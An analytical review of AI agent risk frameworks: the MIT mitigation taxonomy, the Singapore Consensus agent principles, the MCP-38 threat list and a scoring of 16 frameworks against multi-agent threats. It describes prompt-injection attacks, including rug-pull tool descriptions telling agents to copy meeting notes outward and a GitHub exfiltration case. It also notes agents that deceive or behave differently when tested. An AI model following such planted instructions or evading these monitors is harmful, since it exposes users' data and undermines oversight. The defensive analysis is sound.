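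The team built an initial taxonomy from four documents, looked for measures that did not fit, changed the taxonomy to accommodate them, and tried it on another document. After three rounds, it classified the remaining measures. Of the 831 measures, 815 (98%) fit the taxonomy. This high share partly reflects the procedure, because the team had adjusted the categories to fit some of the same documents.

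Two of the 23 subcategories, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", hold 252 measures, or 30% of the total. "Risk management" includes assessing whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, applying a formal method of hazard analysis, and updating the checks a company makes before it buys generative AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that an organisation could claim to be doing risk management by doing nearly anything that identifies, evaluates or reduces a risk. Every measure in the database lowers a risk by definition, so the label could apply to almost all of them.

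Experts were also unsure what the term meant. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, one of the 13 sources, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

The "Testing and auditing" subcategory covers internal and external audits, benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). A company that runs a small bug bounty and one that submits to a full independent audit could both claim to do testing and auditing.

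The initiative is considering splitting testing and auditing by lifecycle stage, by who conducts the evaluation, or by what it assesses. Separating internal from external evaluators would be particularly useful to a regulator, because a company controls the scope of its own tests. One option for risk management is to separate risk assessment from risk treatment.

The 16 measures that did not fit any category come from eight of the 13 documents. Some concern communication, such as avoiding hype and testifying to policymakers. Others describe broad conditions, such as a safety culture, which Saeri and colleagues find hard to translate into discrete actions. Four, from the Unified Control Framework, cover system integration, maintenance, scaling and staff training. Leaving out staff training matters for risks such as the erosion of workers' skills.

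### What the language models got wrong

The team originally planned to rely heavily on language models to extract the measures from documents. Partway through, it discovered that the models it was using, Claude and ChatGPT, had missed some measures, combined several into one, and invented others.

A reviewer can catch an invented measure by looking for it in the source, but has to reread the whole document to find a missing one. Combined measures are a particular problem for a taxonomy because they consolidate the list without anyone having decided to do so. If a model turns "internal audit" and "independent audit" into "audits", nobody can later separate them without going back to the original text.

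The team responded with a manual audit. Members checked the database against the documents for missing or spurious measures. One member then read each measure with the model's proposed category and reasoning, and accepted or changed the category. Several members cross-checked the results for consistency.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably automate extraction. They found the models more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion. The paper gives no error rates, and a reviewer may accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong. The models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

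In a related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the US, covered each type of risk. The model tended to overrate coverage in documents that contained governance-related language. Multi-agent risks still ranked among the five least covered types. Because this bias inflates coverage ratings, the gap is probably real within this collection.

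### From a measure back to its risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative points out that a company worried about misinformation probably needs different measures from one worried about a model's dangerous capabilities. Neither company can yet use the taxonomy to find the subcategories relevant to its risk, because many of the source measures do not specify which risk they address.

Saeri and colleagues recorded how each document connects its measures to risks. Adding up their figures gives the following totals:

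| Link between measures and risks | Documents | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 |
| Implied by the wording | 2 | 221 |
| None | 4 | 71 |

Documents with explicit links therefore supply 65% of the measures, although not every measure in them necessarily has a link. The team did not carry the links into the database, which has an identifier, a name and a description for each measure but no field for the risk. A user can look for a link in a measure's source, but each source has its own list of risks, so someone would have to reconcile those lists before combining the links.

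For some measures, leaving out the risk may not be a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a newer edition of one of the 13 sources, lists practices chosen because they help with many types of risk, including some unexpected ones. A confidential channel for whistleblowers is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. A watermark on AI-generated images has a much narrower purpose, and its entry should state that purpose.

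Work on linking the risk and mitigation taxonomies has started, but in April 2026 Michaels, Saeri and Slattery were still only exploring a systematic mapping. Their *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. The December preprint also does not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to separate measures from evidence of their effectiveness.

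In a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Eisenberg writes that the draft taxonomy informed how Credo AI organised the control mappings in its later framework. Because Credo AI and MIT have each drawn on the other's work, any similarity between their categories is weak evidence that either set is right.

### Nine measures on model alignment

Only nine of the 831 measures, from five of the documents, concern model alignment. This category covers technical methods for making AI systems follow human values and intentions, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative highlights the small number because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It also warns that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it, and that the counts depend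 on where the team drew the boundaries.

Unlearning and training against adversarial inputs also change how a model behaves, but the taxonomy puts them under model safety engineering, which has 38 measures. Merging the two subcategories would give 47 measures and raise the share of the total from 1% to nearly 6%.

The counts also depend on how finely each source divides its advice. A NIST document on generative AI supplies 203 measures and a UK government document supplies 170, together 45% of the database. The Californian bill supplies ten. A single entry on alignment training may represent years of research, while a governance document may list every step of a procedure separately. Counting documents instead of measures reduces this distortion. Alignment and staged deployment each appear in five of the 13 documents.

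The choice of sources matters too, because the team looked for frameworks of measures that organisations could adopt, chose them without a systematic search, and left out the technical research literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both risk management practices and technical measures, but it discusses adversarial training and content filters outside its table of risk management practices, so someone who counted only the table would miss them.

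A company choosing from these 13 documents would find few distinct alignment measures. If it built its programme from the largest subcategories, it would have many tests and procedures but might have nothing that changes its models' goals. We can't tell from the counts whether developers neglect alignment or whether more entries would make anyone safer.

### Responses to real incidents

Recommendations may also differ from what organisations do after something goes wrong. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the MIT taxonomy for relying only on published frameworks. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to search 9,705 news articles for responses to AI incidents, and obtained usable ones from 6,893.

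They then added four categories to the taxonomy: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. They also added two subcategories to the existing categories. One of these, training and supportive measures, would cover the staff training that the MIT team could not classify.

The model could assign up to five labels to the responses in each article. Of the 23,994 labels it assigned, 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, which is the number of new-subcategory labels divided by the 14,365 labels in the old subcategories. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

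Some of the additions overlap with existing controls or are not controls at all. Withdrawing a faulty system is close to emergency shutdown, which the MIT taxonomy already includes under incident response. Denying responsibility does not make harm less likely or less severe, and the paper describes denial as a way to limit liability. News articles also probably overrepresent public responses such as lawsuits, since a company that quietly restricts an agent's permissions is unlikely to make the news.

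Checks on the classification were limited. Popchanovska and her co-authors reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and treated a label as accurate when they agreed on it. When they changed the prompt, the share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3%. This shows the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

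## Ten principles for agent hazards in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, is mainly a research agenda. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries developed it around a meeting in Singapore that May. A companion report on agents in the same volume condenses hazards from earlier lists into ten and pairs each with one principle for managing AI agents. The first principle is least privilege, which has no obvious place in the Unified Control Framework or the MIT taxonomy.

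### The lists it started from

One source was the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, published in December 2025. Because the list has a fixed length, a new threat has to fit under an existing heading or replace one. OWASP had published a longer guide, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. According to Casper and Mindermann, the guide tells developers to check an agent's access to a tool before the tool runs, limit how often the agent can call tools, and look for attempts to get around its permissions.

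Six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote another of the sources. The New Zealand agency's web page, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), gives its date as 1 May 2026. The full text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), has five categories of risk:

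- privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it
- design and configuration: for example, the system checks permissions only when it starts up
- behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or obeys an attacker
- structure: failures spread through connected agents and tools
- accountability: nobody can tell why the system acted, or whether its answers are accurate.

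The agencies give no total for the risks. Fifteen risks have their own sub-headings, and the design category has no sub-headings. Seven of the sub-headings join two ideas, such as "privilege compromise and scope creep". Splitting those seven and counting the design category as one risk would give 23.

The guidance recommends 108 practices, counting each bullet point in its sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Some overlap. For example, it says three times to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum and warns twice against persuasive language in tool descriptions. The agencies sort risks by type and practices by stage, but they don't say which practices address which risks. A company worried about impersonation therefore has to search all four stages for measures that would help.

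The companion report also draws on research by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to Casper and Mindermann, the Chinese report has a separate threat category for multi-agent systems, which includes deadlocks, overloaded resources and false information spreading between agents.

### A tool that changes after approval

Merging such lists means deciding where each threat belongs, and a study of one widely used protocol shows how difficult that can be. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Each tool has a description in ordinary language, which the agent's model reads when deciding which tool to use. The protocol doesn't check these descriptions, so anyone who can edit one can influence the agent without changing its code.

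*MCP-38* lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined each part of the protocol, asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust there, and compared the results with existing frameworks. They merged threats that had the same root cause and attack surface, and split those that worked differently or needed different countermeasures. Finally, they dropped any threat without documented evidence from a laboratory or a real system.

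The table shows where they place the 38 threats in OWASP's top ten.

| OWASP entry | Threats placed there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | 6 | A user's input contains hostile instructions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | 4 | An attacker chains harmless tools together to leak data |
| Identity and privilege abuse | 3 | Someone steals a credential |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | 10 | A tool package contains malicious code |
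| Unexpected code execution | 5 | A tool runs a command that an attacker supplied |
| Memory and context poisoning | 4 | A retrieved file contains hidden instructions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | 4 | Someone alters messages in transit |
| Cascading failures | 3 | An agent gets stuck in a loop that uses up its budget |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | 4 | A user approves requests without reading them |
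| Rogue agents | 2 | An agent gradually drifts from its user's goal |

The counts add up to 45 because seven threats appear under two entries. For instance, instructions hidden in outside data count as both goal hijack and context poisoning. Similar threats can also appear under different entries. Malicious instructions in a tool's main description fall under supply chain, while those in the description of the tool's inputs fall under context poisoning.

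The hardest case is a tool that changes its behaviour after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. For example, a company might review and approve a calendar tool, and a month later the provider might add an instruction to the tool's description for the agent to copy every meeting note to an outside address. This is a supply-chain problem because the tool came from a supplier, goal hijack because the new text redirects the agent, and tool misuse because the agent now does harm with an approved tool.

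Shen and colleagues relate the rug pull to OWASP's agentic categories in three different ways. In their review of existing frameworks, they write that it falls into several categories and has no precise single mapping. Their comparison table lists it only under supply chain. Their evaluation includes it among threats with no OWASP counterpart.

The choice matters if a company assigns each entry to a team. A purchasing team responsible for "supply chain" may check a tool once, before approval, but the attack happens afterwards. A better control is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved description and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. MCP has no built-in way to do this, so the company would have to add the check and make someone responsible for it.

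### Ten hazards and ten principles

The companion report groups its principles by stage of the agent lifecycle. The first three cover design and development, the next three cover testing and deployment, and the last four cover operation.

| Principle | Hazard | Example practices |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent gains or uses abilities beyond its task | Permissions for each task, limits that change as the agent runs |
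| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority | Unique identifiers, records of delegation, managed credentials |
| Auditability | The agent's actions leave no record | Tamper-evident logs of tool calls and their results |
| Validated deployment | A company releases a system without knowing how it fails | Agent-specific tests, release thresholds, phased rollout |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit weaknesses that ordinary tests miss | Red teaming of tool use, supply-chain checks |
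| Multi-agent stability | Failures spread and grow among agents | Models of how errors travel, system-wide limits |
| Runtime assurance | Behaviour drifts outside its limits without anyone noticing | Comparison with normal behaviour, memory checks |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse a harmful action | Off switches the agent cannot tamper with, rollback |
| Legibility | People cannot understand the agent's decisions | Traces of the whole task, monitoring of written reasoning |
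| Human oversight | The agent takes serious actions without meaningful review | Approval for high-stakes actions, levels of autonomy |

Three of the principles cover information about what an agent did. Traceable identity establishes who acted, auditability lets an investigator reconstruct the actions, and legibility lets people understand the reasons. A complete log could satisfy auditability but be unreadable to the person responsible for the agent. A readable explanation can also be wrong. Anthropic research cited in the companion report found that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

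The companion report favours identity credentials that show whom an agent is acting for. An agent that logs in as its user leaves records that look as if the user did everything. A delegated credential lets the receiving system see both the agent and the person who authorised it, and check what that person allowed. Some agents exist for only a few minutes, so their credentials need to expire just as quickly.

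Validated deployment makes an agent's autonomy depend on evidence from tests and experience. A company might first let an agent only propose actions, then let it carry out reversible ones, and give it more freedom if the evidence justifies it. Amazon's cloud business has a version in which the system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

Multi-agent stability is a separate principle because testing agents one at a time does not show that they work safely together. Practices include limiting how many agents can run at once and how far one agent can pass work down a chain. The companion report cites OWASP's advice to cap in advance how much of a system a single failure can affect.

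Interruptibility can involve several levels of response to a running agent. IBM's framework first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shuts it down permanently. The off switch has to be outside the agent's software so that the agent cannot disable it. Stopping an agent does not undo its past actions, so the companion report also calls for ways to reverse them, for example by grouping actions into units that an operator can roll back together.

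People who see a confirmation request every few minutes start to approve without reading, a known weakness of human oversight called approval fatigue. Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend requiring approval only for actions that are risky, irreversible or unusual, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use give this some support, since experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often.

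The ten principles make it easier to divide the work. For each one, the companion report lists what developers, deployers or cloud platforms should do and which tasks they share. Ten headings are also few enough for a regulator to compare with existing law, as the report does for rules from the EU, the US, China and Singapore.

Pairing hazards with principles is less informative than it looks, because six of the ten hazards describe the absence of the measure next to them. For example, the hazard for auditability is that nobody records the agent's actions, and the hazard for interruptibility is that nobody can stop the agent. Defining hazards this way guarantees that the table covers them, as with "missing logging" in *AgentRiskBOM*. The table also does not show where each entry in the source lists went, so a reader cannot check whether it includes all of OWASP's ten entries or the agencies'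 fifteen sub-headings.

### Least privilege in practice

An administrator traditionally applies least privilege once, when setting up an account for a particular role. For agents, the companion report recommends changing permissions whenever the task changes and requiring explicit authorisation for any extra access.

Suppose an office agent reads invoices, updates the accounts and emails suppliers. If its permissions are based on its role, it has all three kinds of access all day. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the accounts to a stranger, the agent can do it. With task-scoped permissions, the agent can't access the accounts or send email while it is reading invoices, so it can't carry out the instruction then. But it could still store the instruction in its memory and act on it later, when it has access to email.

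The timing of the permission check matters too. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and relies on the saved result. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses the agent's standing access to reach account-management functions. Because the agents share a poorly divided environment, the attacker can then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation for every request, and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when the agent needs them.

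Permissions control what an agent may ask for, while isolation limits what it can reach if it, or someone who has taken it over, ignores the rules. Anthropic argues that isolation requires limits on both files and network connections. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and one that can change system files may be able to remove its own network restrictions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has network access switched off by default and can edit only the files in its current workspace.

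No single organisation controls all of this. Casper and Mindermann divide the work as follows:

- The agent's developer builds the permission system and the checks that run before each tool call.
- The deployer decides which access the agent needs in its own setting and which actions require fresh authorisation.
- The cloud platform provides isolated environments with restricted files and networks.

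Whoever controls the product that people use is responsible for enforcing isolation. With open-source agents, that is often the deployer. Huawei's cloud business warns that, without isolation, the open-source agent OpenClaw runs directly on a computer with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the machine. The company also advises people not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

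In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and never reviews the decision. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains all of that access. Tight permissions prevent this, but the main practical difficulty is that they also interrupt work whenever the agent needs something nobody anticipated. This will happen often, because companies use agents partly for tasks whose steps they can't specify in advance.

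Someone also has to decide what the current task is. If the agent infers the task from the text it reads, an attacker can widen the agent's permissions by planting text. So the agencies say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval.

An agent can do harm even within correct limits. The agencies describe an update agent with broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. Narrower permissions would have protected the logs. But in another example, an agent whose job is to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts. Least privilege would not necessarily prevent this, because an agent that manages updates needs some control over them.

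### Following one attack through the table

A single incident can involve many of the principles, as an attack from early 2025 shows. According to Shen and colleagues, attackers added malicious files to public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. When a developer's AI assistant read one of these files, hidden instructions made it use a second tool to take sensitive data from private repositories. The attackers did not need to break out of a sandbox, because the assistant already had access to the private repositories.

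The table below applies the companion report's principles to each step.

| Step | Relevant principle | How it could help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants instructions | Adversarial resilience | Testers find out whether the agent obeys such text | The attacker uses wording the testers did not try |
| The agent reads them and changes its plan | Runtime assurance | A monitor notices that the new action does not fit the request | The action resembles normal work |
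| The agent opens private repositories | Least privilege | The agent has access only to the public repository | The developer's task really requires both |
| The agent sends the data out | Human oversight | A person must approve the transfer | The person approves out of habit |
| The company investigates | Auditability and traceable identity | Logs show what the agent did and for whom | The data has already gone |

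The companion report places this kind of attack in more than one row. It discusses hidden instructions under adversarial resilience and lists "manipulated context" as an example of a hazard for runtime assurance. A company that looked only at the adversarial resilience row would find red teaming, supply-chain checks and sandbox testing, which are useful before release but would not stop the data from leaving.

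Casper and Mindermann would probably accept this, since they conclude that managing agents requires defence in depth. The one-to-one table is still a poor guide to choosing controls, because it doesn't show which principles a company has to combine.

It also hides common-cause failures. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, the attacker acts through the agent's real identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and nobody raises an alarm. Monitoring, logging and access control all rely on that identity. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems that check one another and running agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

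Products for these tasks are incomplete. Shen and colleagues checked five MCP security tools against their list of 38 threats and reported that the tools together covered at most 18, but the threats they list for each tool include only ten distinct ones. None of the tools covered approval fatigue or instructions hidden in outside data, the method used in the GitHub attack.

### How much agreement is worth

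The companion report justifies the principles by convergence, meaning that several developers and governments have recommended or adopted the same measure. Casper and Mindermann look for cases where this happened independently and treat them as a guide for practitioners. The report does not measure how much any of the principles reduces harm.

Independent agreement would be good evidence, but if ten organisations read each other's work, the tenth recommendation adds much less than the first. A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly the value falls. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

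n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI guidance, but there are several reasons to expect that it is well above zero.

The source lists refer to one another. The six agencies recommend OWASP's material for identifying threats and list its agentic top ten as further reading. The companion report takes hazards from OWASP, the agencies and TC260, and later cites all three as evidence that organisations agree on the answers. Shen and colleagues name an OWASP document as a main source for 21 of their 38 threats, so it's unsurprising that their list covers all ten of OWASP's agentic entries.

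Some of the people overlap as well. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped write the Singapore Consensus and supplied much of its secretariat, and the companion report cites the authority's framework, or a case study based on it, for six of the ten principles. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei contributed in a personal capacity, and the companion report uses those companies' practices as examples. Leung, who co-wrote *MCP-38*, also contributed.

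The companion report quotes submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity to a single US government consultation on agent security. Because the companies were answering the same questions, their similar answers may partly reflect how the government framed the problem.

None of this makes the principles wrong. Overlap is natural in a small field, and experts who read each other's work can correct errors as well as repeat them. What companies build is stronger evidence than what they recommend. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Tencent are competitors, and all four have built isolated environments for agents. This shows that isolation is practical and that companies think it is worth paying for. However, they could have copied the idea, and we still don't know how many attacks isolation stops.

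The evidence also differs between principles, which a company would overlook if it gave all ten equal weight. Least privilege comes from established security engineering, and interoperable tools support it. Multi-agent stability is much newer, and Casper and Mindermann describe the security of multi-agent systems as an open problem. Human approval has wide support, but Anthropic and Perplexity warned in their submissions that approval fatigue undermines it.

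### What the ten principles leave out

Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory. They describe the companion report as a map of current practice for future research to build on, not a definitive framework, and they don't claim that its list of hazards is complete. They also exclude risks that agents inherit from the underlying AI models unless acting as an agent makes them worse. This helps explain why the risk of inaccurate answers, which the agencies identify, has no principle of its own.

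The most serious omission is an agent that works as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goal. The companion report's controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Runtime assurance checks for departures from the behaviour a company approved, so it would miss a bad goal already present at approval. Testing before release should find such goals, but the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

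The agencies list goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour among their risks, so the companion report had these hazards in one of its sources and set them aside. A company that reads only the ten principles will miss the discussion of them in the main part of the Singapore Consensus, and its call for research on tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested.

The companion report also does not cover harm that spreads through society to people who have nothing to do with the agent. A company could apply every principle to an agent that screens job applicants and still contribute to a labour market in which many employers reject the same people. Each decision would be authorised, logged and reversible, but no single log would show the pattern.

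Agents that improve themselves create a problem for the whole scheme. A company tests an agent, approves it and watches for deviations, but an agent that learns from experience is meant to change, so the company would have to distinguish improvement from drift each time it did. Casper and Mindermann say such agents will need different methods of assessment.

They also leave the retirement of agents to future work. When an organisation stops using an agent, it has to cancel the agent's credentials, shut down any other agents that the agent started, and keep records an investigator might need. A forgotten agent with valid credentials violates least privilege because it still has access but no longer has a task.

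The six agencies also give advice that is not among the ten principles. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. Organisations that follow this advice give up some of the benefits of agents. But like least privilege, it limits the damage from a misaligned agent even if nobody discovers the misalignment.

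## 193 multi-agent threats scored against 16 frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They relied on counting, whereas the case for the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus rests on agreement between organisations. OWASP's material on agents ranked first, covering 65.3% of the threats. On the same scores, its coverage is 14.5% if a threat counts as covered only when the framework offers a direct and specific countermeasure.

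The paper is a reply to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a US government call for comments.

### From 1,700 candidates to 193 items

Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then had a language model search it for threats. The model had to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. The search produced about 1,700 candidate threats, which fell into twelve domains.

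A reviewer with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI checked whether the candidates were technically sound, specific to multi-agent systems and distinct from known risks. The team revised or removed the ones that failed. The paper's abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes only this one reviewer and calls the review an initial one.

It is unclear how the candidates were reduced to 193 items. After the review, the team still had about 1,700 threats. It planned a separate literature search for each one and sorted them by maturity, according to whether attackers already used them, only a theoretical argument or a demonstration supported them, or they were still emerging. The scoring then uses 193 "main" items in nine categories. The paper gives no rule for merging threats and does not explain why twelve domains became nine categories. In the category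 on tools, the numbering skips from the fourth item to the sixth and then to the eighth. The team may have removed or merged the missing items, but it did not record what happened to their contents.

The items also differ greatly in size, since each is a heading with one or more specific threats under it. The item on instructions injected through tools and plug-ins contains nine threats, including poisoned tool descriptions and ambiguous descriptions that make an agent pick the wrong function. Another item covers only the unpredictability of one planning method, yet both count once. *MCP-38*, by contrast, states its rule for merging, so readers can at least dispute its decisions.

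### How the headline depends on the scoring rule

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Coverage is the share of items with at least a 2:

coverage = (items scoring 2 + items scoring 3) / 193

For OWASP, the published percentages imply that 98 of the 193 items scored 2 and 28 scored 3, a total of 126, or 65.3%. These counts also reproduce the paper's reported average score of 1.798, so the headline figure includes the moderate scores.

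The table compares three rules for the seven frameworks whose scores the paper describes in enough detail. The last column gives half credit for a 2. The percentages in the last two columns are partly calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Framework | Publisher | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 only | Half credit for a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Security community | 65.3% | 14.5% | 39.9% |
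| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | US Defense Department | 62.2% | 4.7% | 33.4% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Two Amazon security specialists | 62.2% | 3.1% | 32.6% |
| MITRE ATLAS | US research non-profit | 52.8% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| Multilayer Framework | EU cybersecurity agency | 50.8% | 1.0% | 25.9% |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 48.7% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| AI Accountability Framework | US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% | 0% | 20.5% |

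OWASP leads under all three rules, but the order below it changes. If only direct mitigation counts, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems with matching countermeasures, rises from fourth to second, and NIST's framework rises from sixth to third among these seven. Guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit rank last of all 16, covering 6.2%.

A framework can score a 2, for moderate coverage, on many threats just by setting a general duty to monitor a system or protect its data. The Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework tells auditors what to ask about a federal agency's governance, data, performance and monitoring. It covers 79 of the 193 threats because of such general duties, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it contains no specific technical controls. A company that adopted it would know whom to hold responsible after an attack, but would have to find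 the defences elsewhere.

Only five of the 193 threats score 1 in every framework, so at least one of the 16 gives moderate guidance on each of the other 188 (97%). For a company that can combine frameworks, this more reassuring figure is as relevant as the 65.3%. Such a company would also want to know which second framework adds most to OWASP's, but the paper ranks the frameworks only individually.

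Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. OWASP leads the two frameworks tied for second place by six items. The paper recommends the Defense Department's toolkit for the operational phase, where it averages 1.651 against OWASP's 1.642, a gap equal to one point on one of the phase's 109 items. The paper does not report how many people assigned the scores or how often they agreed.

### The claim about majority coverage

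The abstract states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. The analysis section contradicts this if "coverage" means the same thing as it does in the ranking.

Suppose a framework covers a share *c* of the items in a category. Its average is highest when every covered item scores 3 and every other item scores 1, which gives 1 + 2*c*. An average of *a* is therefore possible only if

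c ≥ (a − 1) / 2

The table applies this to the best average in each category. The last column shows the smallest number of items the leading framework could cover and still reach that average.

| Category | Items | Leading framework | Average | Minimum covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 (52%) |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.71 | 12 (35%) |
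| Injection | 7 | OWASP, the toolkit and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 (57%) |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 (58%) |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 (56%) |
| Non-determinism | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.68 | 12 (35%) |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 (56%) |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | EU agency's framework | 1.83 | 5 (42%) |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 (56%) |

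In six of the nine categories, at least one framework must cover more than half the items. The abstract also gives 2 as the minimum average to expect, and the best framework reaches it in the same six categories.

The abstract may be using "coverage" to mean direct mitigation only. That could make the claim true, but the paper doesn't give the number of 3s in each category, which readers would need to check it. More likely, the sentence garbles a chart caption. According to the caption, no category's average across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which most frameworks would provide meaningful coverage. That statement is about most frameworks, not most threats as in the abstract, and it fits the data, since the highest category average is 1.578.

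The 1.6 threshold has no explanation either. A category would average 1.5 if half the frameworks scored 2 on every item in it and the other half scored 1, and two categories average more than that.

### The weakest categories and the five uncovered items

Averaged over all frameworks, non-determinism scores lowest, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340 and trust exploitation at 1.369. Memory poisoning scores highest. The scale starts at 1, so an average of 1.231 is only about 12% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

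Non-determinism means that an agent can act differently when given the same task twice, partly because language models generate text with some randomness. An agent may behave well in testing and then, after release, choose a plan that never came up in the tests. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most frameworks assume that systems follow predictable steps.

The low score doesn't necessarily mean 34 new controls are needed. Google's guidance on agents, another of the 16 frameworks, recommends fixed rules that run outside the AI model and check each action before it happens. Because the rules apply to any plan the model produces, they can limit what an unexpected plan does, though they can't make the agent predictable.

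The five items that no framework covers are:

- misuse of the settings that limit an agent's resources or make it more efficient
- data leakage through the saved state of a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples many possible sequences of actions
- unpredictable plans from Monte Carlo tree search
- unpredictable plans from hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks
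- other ways of exploiting trust between agents.

Three of the five concern two planning methods, so a company whose agents use neither can ignore them. The last is a catch-all category that doesn't name its threats, so no framework could offer specific measures against them. Nguyen and colleagues call the five the frontier where new frameworks are most urgently needed. That seems too strong, because a lack of coverage doesn't show how often a threat occurs or how much damage it does.

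### Risks that come with human approval

Human approval is usually a single control family, but the catalogue of 193 threats also lists it as a source of risk. Two of the catalogue's items, which together contain nine specific threats, mostly concern what people see and approve.

Some of these threats come from the number of approval requests. Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five requests, all displayed equally prominently. The extra requests make approval fatigue more likely.

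Others come from how software summarises an agent's proposed actions. A request to "update customer record" may mean a direct change to a live database. In a multi-agent system, the reviewer may see the first agent's plan but not the payments or notifications that other agents will trigger as a result. Even a careful reviewer can therefore approve something harmful, and more time or training would not help because the necessary information isn't on the screen.

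Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers within a few hours, which removes the control at night, at weekends and whenever reviewers are overloaded. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that an unanswered request should fail or pass to another person, and that risky actions should have longer time limits and more than one approver.

Most of these entries describe ways approval can fail, so they belong to its residual risk. An agent that needed no approval could make the same harmful change to the database. In Politano's scheme, reviewer fatigue would be a cause of the unauthorised change, so it would not get its own entry.

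Human approval can leave an organisation worse off. Managers may give an agent broader access because they believe a person checks everything it does. Requiring approval for more actions can also make each review less effective. Suppose a reviewer checks ten payments a day and catches nine in ten bad ones. The company then requires approval for every action, the reviewer gets 200 requests a day, and the catch rate for bad payments falls to three in ten. A risk-to-control mapping would list human approval against more risks than before, although protection against bad payments had fallen by two thirds.

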